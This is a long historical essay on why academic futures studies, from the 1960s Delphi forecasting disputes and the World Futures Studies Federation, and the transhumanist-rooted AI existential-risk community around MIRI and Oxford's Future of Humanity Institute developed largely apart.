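# Why academic futures studies and the AI existential risk community developed apart

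## The two communities and how far apart they are

Futures studies and AI existential risk research both study the long-term future of humanity. Futures studies is an academic field with its own degrees, journals and professional bodies. It grew out of sociology and the policy sciences and took its present shape in the 1960s and 1970s. AI existential risk research began around the turn of the century among philosophers and technologists, and it concentrates on the chance that advanced artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The two fields cover much of the same subject matter, but mostly different people work in them, and nobody seems to have written a study of why.

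### Futures studies

Futures studies has a plural name because futurists, as people in the field call themselves, generally hold that there are many possible futures rather than one that can be predicted, and that present choices open up some and rule out others. The French thinker Bertrand de Jouvenel gave this view its classic form in *The Art of Conjecture* (1967). Kristóf (2024), in *Development tendencies and turning points of futures studies*, summarizes de Jouvenel's view that people can only conjecture about the future, not know it, so studying it is an art and not a science.

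Futurists sort futures into three kinds. A possible future could happen, a probable future will likely happen if current trends and policies continue, and a preferable future is one that somebody judges desirable. For a coastal town, sudden abandonment is a possible future, a slow decline behind higher sea walls may be the probable one, and the preferable one depends on whom you ask. The American policy scientist Harold Lasswell used the scheme as a procedure for exploring where present policies lead, then comparing the alternatives and choosing the ones that would bring about the future society prefers.

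Forecasting means estimating the probability of a defined event or the future value of a variable, such as the chance of a recession next year or the price of oil in 2040. Foresight is the wider set of methods, many of them qualitative, for exploring several futures and preparing for them. The International Science Council's *A guide to anticipation* (2024) describes foresight as a way for decision-makers to anticipate possible futures, one that should be inclusive and draw on many disciplines. The best-known foresight tool is the scenario, a structured account of one way the future could go, usually one of a set. Another tool is the Delphi method, which comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that did much of its early work for the military. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see the rest of the group's answers, and may revise their own in the next round.

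Most of the founding texts of futures studies date from the 1960s. Fred Polak's *The Image of the Future* (1961) tied the rise and fall of civilisations to how they pictured the future. Dennis Gabor's *Inventing the Future* (1963) is the source of the maxim that people cannot predict the future but can invent futures. Herman Kahn's books on nuclear war introduced scenarios. *The Limits to Growth* followed in 1972. This computer study for the Club of Rome, an association of scientists, economists and officials, warned that population, industry and pollution would reach the planet's limits within a century if existing trends continued.

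Kristóf and Nováky (2023), in *The Story of Futures Studies*, date the field's emergence as a discipline to the same period. The World Future Society started in 1966 and the World Futures Studies Federation in 1973. The two most influential journals, *Futures* and *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, began in 1968 and 1969. The University of Massachusetts opened a doctoral programme in 1969 and the University of Houston–Clear Lake a master's degree in 1975. Programmes in Berlin and Turku followed some decades later. Outside the universities, futurists work as consultants, in corporate strategy departments and in government planning. The field has no clear boundary, because many economic forecasters and risk managers do similar work without calling themselves futurists.

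A typical futures studies project today is a foresight exercise for a client, such as a ministry setting research priorities or a company unsure of its market. The team looks for early signs of change, collects the views of experts and sometimes of the public, writes a few contrasting scenarios and asks what the client should do in each. Kristóf and Nováky report that practical projects like these have dominated since about 2010. They also cite Hyeonju Son, a historian of the field, who complains that the work has become business-oriented and pays less attention to the future of humanity and to future generations. The AI existential risk community, which is mainly concerned with those subjects, was expanding during the same years.

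### The AI existential risk community

That community took its central term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a 2002 paper, he called a risk existential if the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, treat that paper as the start of existential risk studies as a unified field.

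Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. A collapse from which civilisation never recovered would count, and so would a permanent plateau, however comfortable. His four categories of outcome illustrate the potential he has in mind. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. In a "crunch", humans survive but never develop into posthumans, beings with capacities far beyond ours. In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is narrow and undesirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things we value. Calling a crunch a catastrophe makes little sense unless becoming posthuman is desirable, so the definition assumes what futurists call a preferable future.

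The AI existential risk community consists of the researchers, forums, institutes and funders that treat advanced AI as a leading existential risk. Other existential risks include asteroids, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. The community worries mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, and about any more powerful systems that come after it. Some members do technical research on making such systems safe, and some work on AI strategy, the study of what governments, laboratories and others should do as AI becomes more capable.

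Of the AI existential risk community's books, outsiders are most likely to know Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Its best-known groups include Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the online forum LessWrong. Much of its money and many of its people come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many effective altruists accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The community has no equivalent of the futures degree, and the doctoral students that the Oxford institute funded took their degrees in existing subjects such as law, engineering and zoology.

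Existential risk research typically starts from an argument and tries to reach a number, or at least a bound. An early and extreme case is the doomsday argument, which the philosopher John Leslie defended at length. It treats you as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live, about 100 billion of whom have lived so far. If the eventual total is 200 billion, your chance of being among the first 100 billion is one half. If the total is 100 trillion, the chance is one in a thousand. Your early position therefore favours the smaller total by 500 to 1, so you should raise your estimate of the chance of near-term extinction. Beard and Torres observe that existential risk researchers widely accept arguments of this type and that outsiders are generally sceptical.

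The work on AI is less exotic. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute's final report (Sandberg, 2024), describes a mathematical model of several teams racing to build powerful AI, in which winner-takes-all conditions push the teams to hurry and be less cautious. In Katja Grace's 2017 survey, AI experts expected human-level AI within a few decades and gave a non-trivial probability to extremely bad results, including human extinction.

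### How real the separation is

If the two communities read each other, the histories they write of themselves ought to show it. Mostly they don't.

Kristóf and Nováky's review covers almost a century of futures studies, but neither its text nor its reference list contains the term "existential risk", Bostrom's name or the Future of Humanity Institute. Kristóf's review of the following year, written for the fiftieth anniversary of the World Futures Studies Federation, also leaves out existential risk and Bostrom. Lack of interest in the subject cannot explain these omissions, because both reviews name the collapse of societies as a growing topic. The later review adds AGI and the singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence exceeds human understanding. Its source on the singularity is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom Beard and Torres place in the same early movement as the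 AI risk pioneer Eliezer Yudkowsky. It also cites a systematic review of the risks of AGI, but only to support the remark that AGI will have a profound impact on the world.

The 2023 review warns that current "AI techniques" can make good short-term forecasts and still mislead about the long term. The 2024 version repeats the warning but changes the term to "AGI techniques". The difference between current AI and AGI is close to the whole subject for the AI existential risk community, and it is hard to imagine one of its members swapping the terms.

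Kristóf and Nováky built their shortlist of 23 publications by searching a database for "futures studies", "history" and "review", a search that was unlikely to find a paper by Bostrom. The omission of existential risk research is therefore good evidence that futurists do not count it as part of their field's history, but weaker evidence that individual futurists have never read any.

Sandberg's report, in turn, uses the phrase "futures studies" only once in the running text, in a passing description of what people discussed on the blog Overcoming Bias. The footnotes draw a little more on the field's journals. They include a 1998 paper by Bostrom in the *International Journal of Futures Studies*, a 2019 paper on the long-term trajectories of civilisation in *Foresight*, and Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's much-quoted study of jobs at risk from automation in *Technological Forecasting and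 Social Change*. Sandberg also credits the institute with pioneering the systematic survey of expert communities about the future of AI. That may well be right for AI, but RAND researchers had published on the systematic questioning of experts in 1963, and Sandberg does not mention the connection.

Beard and Torres know more about futures studies. They list it among the fields related to their own, trace it to H. G. Wells's *Anticipations* (1901), and use the formula of possible, probable and preferable futures. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* and *The Limits to Growth* appear both in their prehistory of existential risk studies and in Kristóf and Nováky's history of futures studies, so the two communities share some origins. The accounts diverge after that. Beard and Torres name disaster studies, environmental science and public policy as the outside fields that have lately reshaped existential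 risk research, but not futures studies.

Citation counts would be better evidence than histories, but nobody appears to have counted the citations between the two literatures, which scholars have mapped only separately. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,437 documents on global catastrophic and existential risk using bibliographic coupling, which links documents that cite the same earlier works, and found ten clusters. *A movement matured* (Daye, 2023) analysed which works are cited together in 500 recent futures studies publications and found four closely connected clusters. Mapping both sets of documents in one network would do much to settle how separate the fields are.

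### Where the split is not clean

The best evidence that the two communities were not completely separate comes from Seth Baum, a risk scholar who founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011. In *Confronting Future Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, the introduction to a special issue of *Futures*, Baum (2015) lists disciplines that contribute to research on catastrophic threats, including economics, philosophy and astronomy, and singles out futures studies as "especially active". By then, futures journals had published several special issues and symposia on the subject, as well as many separate articles. *Futures* devoted an issue to human extinction in 2009 and another to the future of research on catastrophic and existential risk in 2018. Baum was praising the field in one of its own journals, but the special issues themselves show that the two communities had some contact.

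Baum, though, was describing the academic study of catastrophic risk in general, not the AI-focused community. Beard and Torres help separate the two by dividing existential risk studies into a transhumanist wave, an effective altruist wave and a more recent wave that looks at whole systems and is less committed to any one ethical theory. Researchers in the systems wave ask how food supplies, climate and institutions fail together, an approach that would be familiar to readers of *The Limits to Growth*. Shahar Avin and colleagues at Cambridge, for example, classify a catastrophe by the critical system that breaks down, the mechanism that spreads the damage around the world and the failure to prevent or contain it. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and researcher in the same wave, complains that the field prefers "sexy" risks with a sudden onset and a technological cause to "unsexy" ones such as soil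 erosion and shortage of fresh water.

Effective altruists ask which problems are important, neglected and tractable, and many of them chose to work on controlling superintelligent machines because it met that test. They looked to computer science for recognition. According to Sandberg, AI practitioners doubted that there was any real science in AI safety, and members of the Oxford institute began publishing at AI conferences partly in response. Researchers who need to convince machine learning specialists have little reason to submit to *Futures*.

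These are tendencies, and people cross between them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an administrator at the Oxford institute, became the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Beard and Torres also warn against treating their waves as closed groups. An article in a futures journal shows that catastrophic risk scholars found the journal a suitable outlet, but not that futurists took up their ideas. The reviews of 2023 and 2024 suggest that futurists took up little of what they read there.

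### Candidate causes

The two communities share a subject and some of their founding books, and both rely on asking experts about the future. Ordinary specialisation is enough to explain why researchers in most academic fields ignore most neighbouring fields, but a gap between two communities with this much in common needs further explanation. Five explanations are worth testing.

Founding identity, recruitment and money help keep the two communities apart. Futurists may have defined their field against the sort of prediction that existential risk researchers later took up. The existential risk community draws its members from philosophy, computing and effective altruism, and its grants from sympathetic donors, so it does not need the older discipline's approval. Many of its researchers put probabilities on events and care about calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how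 often the events happen, while many futurists distrust the whole exercise. The two sides also disagree about values, particularly whether one can say in advance what a good future would be, and about who should take part in deciding.

The differences are well documented in each community's own writing, but the claim that they caused the separation is mostly inference. The closest thing to direct testimony concerns values. Beard and Torres argue that the first wave's commitment to transhumanism and to maximising total well-being limited its "opportunities to cooperate and engage with wider communities", though they do not single out futures studies as one of those communities.

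## How futures studies defined itself against forecasting

The oldest possible cause is a dispute among the founders of futures studies, which ended long before Bostrom wrote about existential risk. In the 1960s, researchers at RAND and their allies in American social science tried to make long-term forecasting a science. A looser group, mostly European and close to the peace movement, thought this was bad philosophy and a danger to democracy. In *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World*, the historian Andersson (2012) describes a clash between people who thought the future had left traces that science could find and people who thought it was still to be made. The second group gave the field its current name and founded its international federation.

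### The Delphi study of 1964

The forecasters' best-known work was a survey, reported in Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). Gordon and Helmer note that governments already plan decades ahead for schools, cities and weapons. Planners have no theory that predicts what the world will be like by then, so they rely on intuition, whether they admit it or not. If intuition is unavoidable, Gordon and Helmer argue, it is better to collect it systematically from people who know the subject.

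They approached about 150 people, and 82 returned at least one questionnaire. Thirty-five of these were RAND staff and seven were RAND consultants. The outsiders included the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, as well as Dennis Gabor and Bertrand de Jouvenel, whom futurists now count among their founders. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart, and its members did not meet to discuss them. The Delphi method keeps experts apart so that no one can prevail through eloquence or rank, and so that they can change their answers without backing down in public.

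In the science panel's first round, Gordon and Helmer asked an open question about which inventions and discoveries were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. They condensed the answers into 49 items. In the second round, each expert distributed 100% of the probability for each item across a series of time periods. Gordon and Helmer used these distributions to calculate the year by which each expert gave the event an even chance, then took the median of those years and the range covering the middle half of the panel. They found reasonable agreement on only ten items. One was reliable weather forecasts, for which the median was 1975 and the middle half ran from 1972 to 1988.

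In the third round, the panel heard about these agreements and could object. The experts gave new estimates for 17 of the other 39 items, some of them reworded, and those whose dates fell outside the majority's range had to explain why. In the last round, the experts saw the minority's reasons next to the majority view and gave two dates, one for a 50% chance and one for a 90% chance.

When panels answered the same questions twice, their opinions converged, and the range covering the middle half of answers typically shrank to about five eighths of its original width. But opinions can converge without better arguments. The median date for widespread use of drugs that alter personality went from 2050 to 2000 to 1983 in three rounds, and Gordon and Helmer could not say how much of the change came from better arguments and how much from their own rewording. They also found that answers varied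 more for more distant events. For an event thirty years away, the middle half of answers typically spanned about thirty years.

The clearest case of rewording is the automation panel's item on machine intelligence, "computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth". At least a quarter of the answers were "never". Gordon and Helmer replaced it with a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150, and the median answer was 1995. They then added that "comprehend" meant only the ability to respond to printed questions in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, and the middle half of the answers narrowed to 1984–2000. The rewording succeeded in removing ambiguity, as Gordon and Helmer say, but the panel had come to agree about a much smaller event than the original one, and its date for that event was still decades too early.

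Other items about machines and automation got these final dates:

| Event | Panel | Median date | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread automatic decision-making in management and national planning | Automation | 1979 | 1977–1997 |
| Direct link between brain and computer that extends human intelligence | Automation | 2010 | 1985–2600 |
| The same link | Science | 2020 | 1990–never |
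| International agreements guaranteeing everyone an economic minimum, paid for by automation | Automation | 2024 | 2018–2100 |

A third of the automation panel expected unemployment to cause social upheaval. Gordon and Helmer themselves warned that an automated economy might need only the ablest people to run it, so that earning a living would become a privilege.

### Helmer's physics and Kahn's wars

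The 1964 report describes its outcome as "in no way" spectacular and does not claim that its predictions are reliable. It defines forecasting as mapping several possible futures rather than predicting a single one, which is close to what its opponents later said in the name of futures studies. It offers only the hope that experts who have to explain their guesses might stumble on the beginnings of a theory.

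Three years later, in *Science Journal* in 1967, Helmer made a bolder claim, promising a method for handling social and political problems "as confidently as we do with problems in physics and chemistry". As Andersson reconstructs the reasoning, computers could now gather and process all the available information about current trends, and the same kind of data processing had made the atomic bomb possible. The 1964 report adds a step missing from this account by proposing to treat a panel of experts as a measuring instrument with a known error. If that worked, social scientists could use expert opinion as physicists use instrument readings. Nobody had shown that it worked, however. People learn a thermometer's error by checking it against other thermometers, and in the 1960s there was no way to check a panel's forecasts for the year 2000.

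One of the panellists raised another difference from physics, that people may react to a forecast but a planet does not react to an astronomer's prediction. Gordon and Helmer answer with simple mathematics. Suppose the experts announce that an event has probability *x*, and let *f(x)* be its probability after the announcement. The forecast is consistent if *f(x)* = *x*, and Gordon and Helmer argue that at least one such value exists whether the announcement makes the event more likely or less. For example, if alarm about a war leads to precautions, so that *f(x)* = 0.3 − 0.5*x*, experts who announce a probability of 20% will be right, because 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2.

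So a forecaster can be honest and correct even when people react to the forecast. But when an announcement makes the event more likely, there may be several values that would each be correct if the experts announced it. The mathematics does not determine which one to announce, so the experts are helping to choose the future they claim to forecast. Gordon and Helmer do not pursue this, and they rejected any suggestion that publishing their own results might change history, although their critics thought that forecasts from military institutes did so all the time.

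Those critics had Herman Kahn in mind even more than Helmer. Andersson calls Kahn, a theorist of nuclear war, the futurists' bête noire. His *On Thermonuclear War* and *The Year 2000*, the latter written with Anthony Wiener, brought catastrophic scenarios to a wide public and got officials interested in the new science. The armed forces wanted to anticipate Soviet strategy, and civilian departments wanted to see further ahead in economic and social policy. Opponents took Kahn's books as proof that forecasters had accepted nuclear war as one more contingency to plan for.

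Not all the Americans were trying to predict the future. In 1964 the sociologist Daniel Bell began organising a group, including Kahn and the anthropologist Margaret Mead, to study the next decades of American society. He wanted to lay out alternatives for policymakers to choose from. He and his circle also wanted to counter Marxism's theory of where history was going with a liberal one.

### Utopia, conjecture and monopoly

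Ossip Flechtheim, a Ukrainian-born Jewish Marxist in exile in New York, coined the word "futurology" in the 1940s for a more systematic kind of utopian thinking. He wanted societies to make rational decisions about the future and did not reject science, but he thought they also needed a picture of what was desirable. He considered forecasting on its own deeply conservative because it projected present trends, including an arms race that might end in annihilation. Utopian thinking let people see such trends as irrational. To show how contested the subject was, he began the German edition of his book *Futurologie* with two encyclopedia entries on it. The West German entry called futurology the systematic and critical analysis of future issues. The East German entry called it the attempt of bourgeois scientists in imperialist states to foresee the development of capitalism.

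De Jouvenel's objection was about knowledge. Facts are about the past, he argued, so a social science that accepts only facts has nothing to say about the future. What one can study are *futuribles*, his contraction of the French for "possible futures", by which he meant the many developments that might grow out of the present. Picking them out takes judgment, and the person who does it has to reflect on that judgment, which is why he called it an art. At a conference at Yale in the mid-1960s, in front of the game theorists John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern by Andersson's account, he complained that game theory narrows the future to a small number of predictable outcomes. (Von Neumann had died in 1957, so the guest list, at least, cannot be right.)

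Robert Jungk, an Austrian journalist who had written a bestseller about the making of the atomic bomb, and Johan Galtung, the Norwegian founder of peace research, were mainly concerned with who owned the results of research on the future. In *Mankind 2000*, the volume they edited in 1969, they warned that "power groups served by experts" could gain a monopoly on foresight. They estimated that governments, armed forces and large corporations had ordered and paid for at least four fifths of the work so far. Rich countries were defining the future for everyone, and poor countries were expected to catch up to where rich countries already were. Jungk and Galtung feared a new kind of tyranny and wanted to prevent it by making the research international and democratic. Jungk later tried to do this through workshops where ordinary citizens worked out what they hoped for and feared.

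RAND's 1964 Delphi study does not quite fit Andersson's account of the method. Andersson writes that Delphi became a symbol of what the critics disliked because it assessed the probability of nuclear war without questioning its desirability. The war panel's median estimate was a 10% chance of another major war within ten years. For twenty-five years, the report gives both 20% and 25% as the median. Gordon and Helmer called even 20% "clearly intolerable". The panel also rated 42 proposals for preventing war by how desirable, effective and likely each one was.

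The forecasters did ask what was desirable, but more than half of the people in the study worked for RAND in one way or another. The panel ranked a build-up of the Western bloc's conventional forces near the top for desirability and American steps towards unilateral disarmament at the bottom. A panel from Galtung's institute in Oslo would probably have ranked them differently. Jungk and Galtung objected to who was being asked, and a better questionnaire would not have answered that objection.

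### From Oslo to Bucharest

The critics' organisation began as Mankind 2000, a project that Jungk and the activist James Wellesley-Wesley launched at a peace conference in London in 1964. Its first big meeting was in Oslo. The Dutch futurist van Steenbergen dates it to 1967 in *The First Fifteen Years*, while Barbieri Masini, in *Origins of the World Futures Studies Federation*, and Andersson both say 1968. Van Steenbergen and Barbieri Masini first joined at the next conference, so neither was there. The earlier date is more likely, because van Steenbergen quotes the meeting's billing as an inaugural conference and says he still regularly uses the published papers, whereas Barbieri Masini places it from memory, in the year when "many things started". The date matters a little because Andersson connects the meeting with the hopes that the Czechoslovak reforms of 1968 aroused, and a meeting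 in 1967 would have come before most of those hopes.

The Kyoto conference in 1970 drew more than 200 participants, about three times as many as Oslo. The Japanese hosts presented a high-tech society to which existing institutions should adapt. Van Steenbergen, who came from the Western student movements, was unimpressed and gave a paper that set "critical" futurology against the "establishment" kind. Participants argued over whether to predict the future or to say what it should be, and whether futurists should advise policymakers or address the public. They could not settle these questions, so they appointed a committee to prepare another conference.

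The committee took the futurists to Bucharest in September 1972 as guests of Nicolae Ceaușescu's government. Romania seemed independent of Moscow at the time, and futurists from both blocs could meet there, though the hosts kept them under surveillance. The participants voted to found a World Futures Studies Federation, with only Michel van Hulten, a Dutchman, voting against. Van Steenbergen remembers the speech against it as impassioned and full of valid arguments, but neither he nor van Hulten could recall those arguments when they spoke by phone years later.

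Futurists do remember a dispute over the "s" in "futures studies". The plural implied that several futures are possible, which contradicted party doctrine, and a party representative at the front of the room stood up to say so. Mircea Malița, the Romanian minister who presided over the conference, later explained that, in the official view, the laws of history and the will of the Party allowed only one future. The evidence for the representative's objection is thin. It comes from Andersson's 2010 interviews with Jim Dator and Masini, two later presidents of the federation. The philosopher Pavel Apostol, one of the conference's organisers, does not mention it in his handwritten account of the disputes there, although a Romanian writing in 1974 had good reason to leave it out. Van Steenbergen independently recalls the plural as the main ideological issue.

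By 1972, the plural "futures" was partly a rebuke to RAND. But the people who objected to it in Bucharest were communists, whereas Gordon and Helmer had described their own work as mapping "possible futures". The futurists were rejecting two kinds of determinism at once, and those from the East took a much greater risk in doing so. Igor Bestuzhev-Lada, the best-known Soviet futurist, apparently faced a threat of prison when he got home.

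The federation was legally established in June 1973 at the Paris headquarters of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture. This is why some histories date it to 1972 and others to 1973. Its statutes committed it to futures studies "addressed to human and social needs" and to critical thinking about the future in every branch of knowledge. The statutes do not condemn forecasting. The founders had agreed to accept different perspectives on the future so that establishment futurologists could join.

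### Mixed company

The federation's early members included state planners such as Jan Tinbergen of the Netherlands and Lars Ingelstam of Sweden, as well as Bestuzhev-Lada, who worked on social prediction in Moscow. Andersson also lists two hardliners, the Israeli policy scientist Yehezkel Dror and Zbigniew Brzezinski, later President Carter's national security adviser. The RAND group never joined, though no rule excluded them. Van Steenbergen attributes the federation's distance from the United States partly to the "anti-think-tank-attitude" of its founders. The federation held no conference in the United States until the second half of the 1980s, and then it chose Hawaii, which he notes is about as far from Washington and New York as one can get in America.

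Forecasters thought their own work had started the field. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, traces much of the early impetus for futures research to forecasting studies at RAND and the American company TRW. Both accounts of the field's origin are partly true, but each leaves out the other side's contribution.

De Jouvenel's Futuribles project, whose association later gave the federation its Paris headquarters, began with a grant from the Ford Foundation. The idea came from a Ford official, Waldemar Nielsen, who probably met de Jouvenel at a seminar of the Congress for Cultural Freedom, an anti-Marxist organisation of intellectuals with links to the CIA. Ford wanted studies of how democratic institutions might develop, partly as a liberal alternative to the planning that poorer countries were adopting under Marxist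 influence. De Jouvenel soon lost interest in country studies and turned to the theory of conjecture. Ford staff complained, and the foundation did not renew the grant when it ended in 1967.

By then de Jouvenel had written *The Art of Conjecture*, which Andersson says became to some extent the bible of the field. Three early members told her that the federation had not known about his American connections. A field that defined itself against the American security establishment thus owed one of its main books to a project from the same network. De Jouvenel wrote the book against his funder's wishes, so this does not discredit it. But the project, along with the fact that he had filled in RAND's questionnaires, suggests that the two camps had closer personal ties than their manifestos implied.

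The federation also struggled to be as international as it claimed. In 1980 it had 152 European members and 71 from North America, against 30 each from Africa and Asia. UNESCO twice turned down its request for a higher status, saying it did not represent the world well enough. According to Andersson, the organisers had earlier rejected an invitation to meet in Tanzania because they doubted that an African country could manage a conference.

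### Courses, journals and clients

After 1973 the federation had very little money. It held its 1976 conference in Dubrovnik, then in Yugoslavia, for about 150 people on a budget of $2,000, and members paid their own way. Barbieri Masini, who became secretary-general in 1974, ran the office from her home after the Rome institute that housed it changed hands. (Andersson writes that she succeeded de Jouvenel as president that year, but by Barbieri Masini's own account Galtung was president and she took over only in 1980.) When the Indian government asked the federation to drop the local organisers of a conference in New Delhi, the federation cancelled the meeting instead and lost the UNESCO money already sent there.

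Teaching produced better results. From the mid-1970s until 1990, the federation's members taught an annual course on futures studies in Dubrovnik, at a university centre that Galtung had helped set up for students from both halves of Europe. Van Steenbergen took seven of his students to the four-week course in 1975, and thinks quite a few later members of the federation started out in these courses. The degree programmes in Massachusetts and Houston were more permanent.

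The forecasters found paying clients sooner. Former RAND scientists and Bell created the Institute for the Future as a "civilian RAND". The first four numbered reports on its publication list are a study of changes in employee benefits that Gordon did for the chemical company DuPont, including a volume on a Delphi survey. The next report, by Helmer, Gordon and colleagues, was on forecasting methods for the state of Connecticut. In 1970, two years before Bucharest, people connected to the institute also took editorial control of *Futures*, one of the field's two leading journals.

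The rest of futures studies eventually also began working for government ministries and companies, the kinds of clients Jungk had known. These clients now commission foresight exercises, and the field still uses the Delphi method in its work for them.

### How much the quarrel explains

The founders of futures studies often said that they rejected the idea of a law-driven science of prediction, and this is well documented. It is reasonable to infer that their view made their successors wary of the AI existential risk community, which revived much of what the founders had objected to. Katja Grace has surveyed experts about when machines will match people, much as RAND did with its automation panel in 1963. The Oxford institute's model of teams racing to build AI reduces the future to a few outcomes, as de Jouvenel said game theory does. The community is also small, based mostly in rich countries,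 and dependent on a few large donors. Those traits alone would arouse suspicion in a futurist who had learned the subject from Jungk and Galtung.

The old quarrel with forecasting does not fully explain why futurists ignored Bostrom's 2002 paper. By then they had been using Delphi surveys and working for corporations for decades, so they had apparently come to accept the method and the clients they once objected to. But they still distrusted anyone who put a single number on the long-term future.

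The founders of futures studies also thought about existential risk. Flechtheim believed that technology had brought humanity to a point between total annihilation and forms of self-realisation it had never known, and Bostrom and Ord write in similar terms. Jungk spent much of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons because they might end civilisation. On what matters most about the future, both men were closer to today's existential risk researchers than to the forecasters who reported on employee benefits at DuPont.

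The quarrel also explains only why futurists neglect existential risk research. Existential risk researchers had no part in it and mostly show no sign of having heard of it, so their neglect of futures studies must have another explanation.

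## How the AI existential risk community formed elsewhere

The AI existential risk community grew out of internet mailing lists in the 1990s. Most of its founders were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. They had their own lists, associations and journal before they had a university institute, and that institute was part of a philosophy faculty, so they never needed futures studies as a place to meet, publish or do research.

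Beard and Torres divide this history into transhumanist, effective altruist and systems waves, which differ in their definitions, values, classifications and methods. The scheme describes the ideas well but gives less detail about who employed the researchers and where they published. These practical matters probably explain the separation from futures studies at least as much as the ideas do. The scheme also stops in 2020, before effective altruism's biggest financial scandal and the closure of the Oxford institute.

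### Mailing lists and the Singularity Institute

The best-known transhumanists of the 1990s were the Extropians. Their name plays on "entropy" because they thought living things could defy decay indefinitely. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, traces the group to Max More in the 1980s and describes its politics as libertarian and often hostile to government. Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, counts among its members Nick Bostrom, Anders Sandberg, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology. Bostrom, Sandberg and Drexler later worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

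Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Gleiberman says that Bostrom and his allies wanted academics and officials to take transhumanism seriously, and that the Extropians' politics had become a liability. In 2002 another leading transhumanist, James Hughes, advised the movement to stress the safety of new technologies and their fair distribution if it wanted public support.

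In a hostile account, Gleiberman calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism and treats talk of existential risk as a respectable way to promote transhumanist technologies. She shows convincingly that many of the people and goals carried over from transhumanism. It is harder to accept that talk of existential risk is a deliberate disguise for promoting AI, because Yudkowsky's institute now wants to stop AI development altogether until someone works out how to make it safe.

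Yudkowsky, who had quit high school to teach himself, founded the institute at 20. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he published "The Singularitarian Principles" months earlier, on 1 January 2000. The first email went out on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and existential risks, in February, and in May he rushed out a new version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" in time for a gathering of the Foresight Institute. Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute to promote nanotechnology, and despite its name, it has little in common with the foresight work that ministries commission.

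On 27 July 2000, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Atkins) founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Beard and Torres date the founding to 2005, but this is probably a slip, since MIRI's own history gives 2000. The date matters because a 2000 founding came before Bostrom's paper on existential risk and well before anyone at Oxford was working on the subject full-time.

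The new institute aimed to speed up progress towards AI smarter than people. Its early fundraising already resembled effective altruism. In a 2002 appeal that Gleiberman quotes, it asked donors whether a small donation could do more good anywhere else. Yudkowsky's excitement about AI later turned to terror, as Ough puts it, and the institute began working on how to make such AI safe.

### Bostrom's paper and the Oxford institute

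Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which had started in 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. The journal's readers already believed it would be a disaster if humans never became posthuman. Bostrom had published in a futures journal before, but few futurists had reason to read a transhumanist one.

By 2003 Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's philosophy faculty. He learned that James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur, planned to fund research on the future at the university, and he made his case to its development office. Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it paid for the Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point in winning Martin over, although institute legend says it happened at a university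 dinner.

Martin was a futurist in the everyday sense. He had written more than 100 books, including one on how computers would change the world that was nominated for a Pulitzer Prize. His gift set up a whole school of research institutes, and Sandberg says that Bostrom's was meant to scan the horizon for long-term, overarching issues. Horizon scanning is a standard foresight task. Martin was therefore funding something close to futures studies, which raises the question of why no futurists seem to have been among the founding staff.

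Bostrom mostly hired people he knew or who thought as he did. Sandberg was a fellow Extropian with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, and Toby Ord was a computer scientist who had become a philosopher. Bostrom told Ough that he wanted brainpower and a willingness to work "where there is not yet a very clear methodology". He seems to have thought that no one had worked on such a methodology, though a futurist could have replied that futures studies had spent forty years developing methods for studying the long-term future.

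The institute was supposed to last three years. At first it had only three paid researchers besides Bostrom, and it worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, partly with European Union money. It published 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007. In 2008 it held a conference on global catastrophic risks, where Yudkowsky spoke.

AI became the institute's main subject later and partly by accident. Bostrom started a book on existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence*. He circulated an early manuscript at the institute's first AI conference in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind spoke. The institute thus had links to the AI industry three years before the book made Bostrom famous.

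### From a blog to a movement

In November 2006 the institute started Overcoming Bias, a group blog about how to think more rationally. Beard and Torres name Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, a research associate of the institute, as its founders. It later became Hanson's personal blog, and the forum LessWrong grew out of it in 2009.

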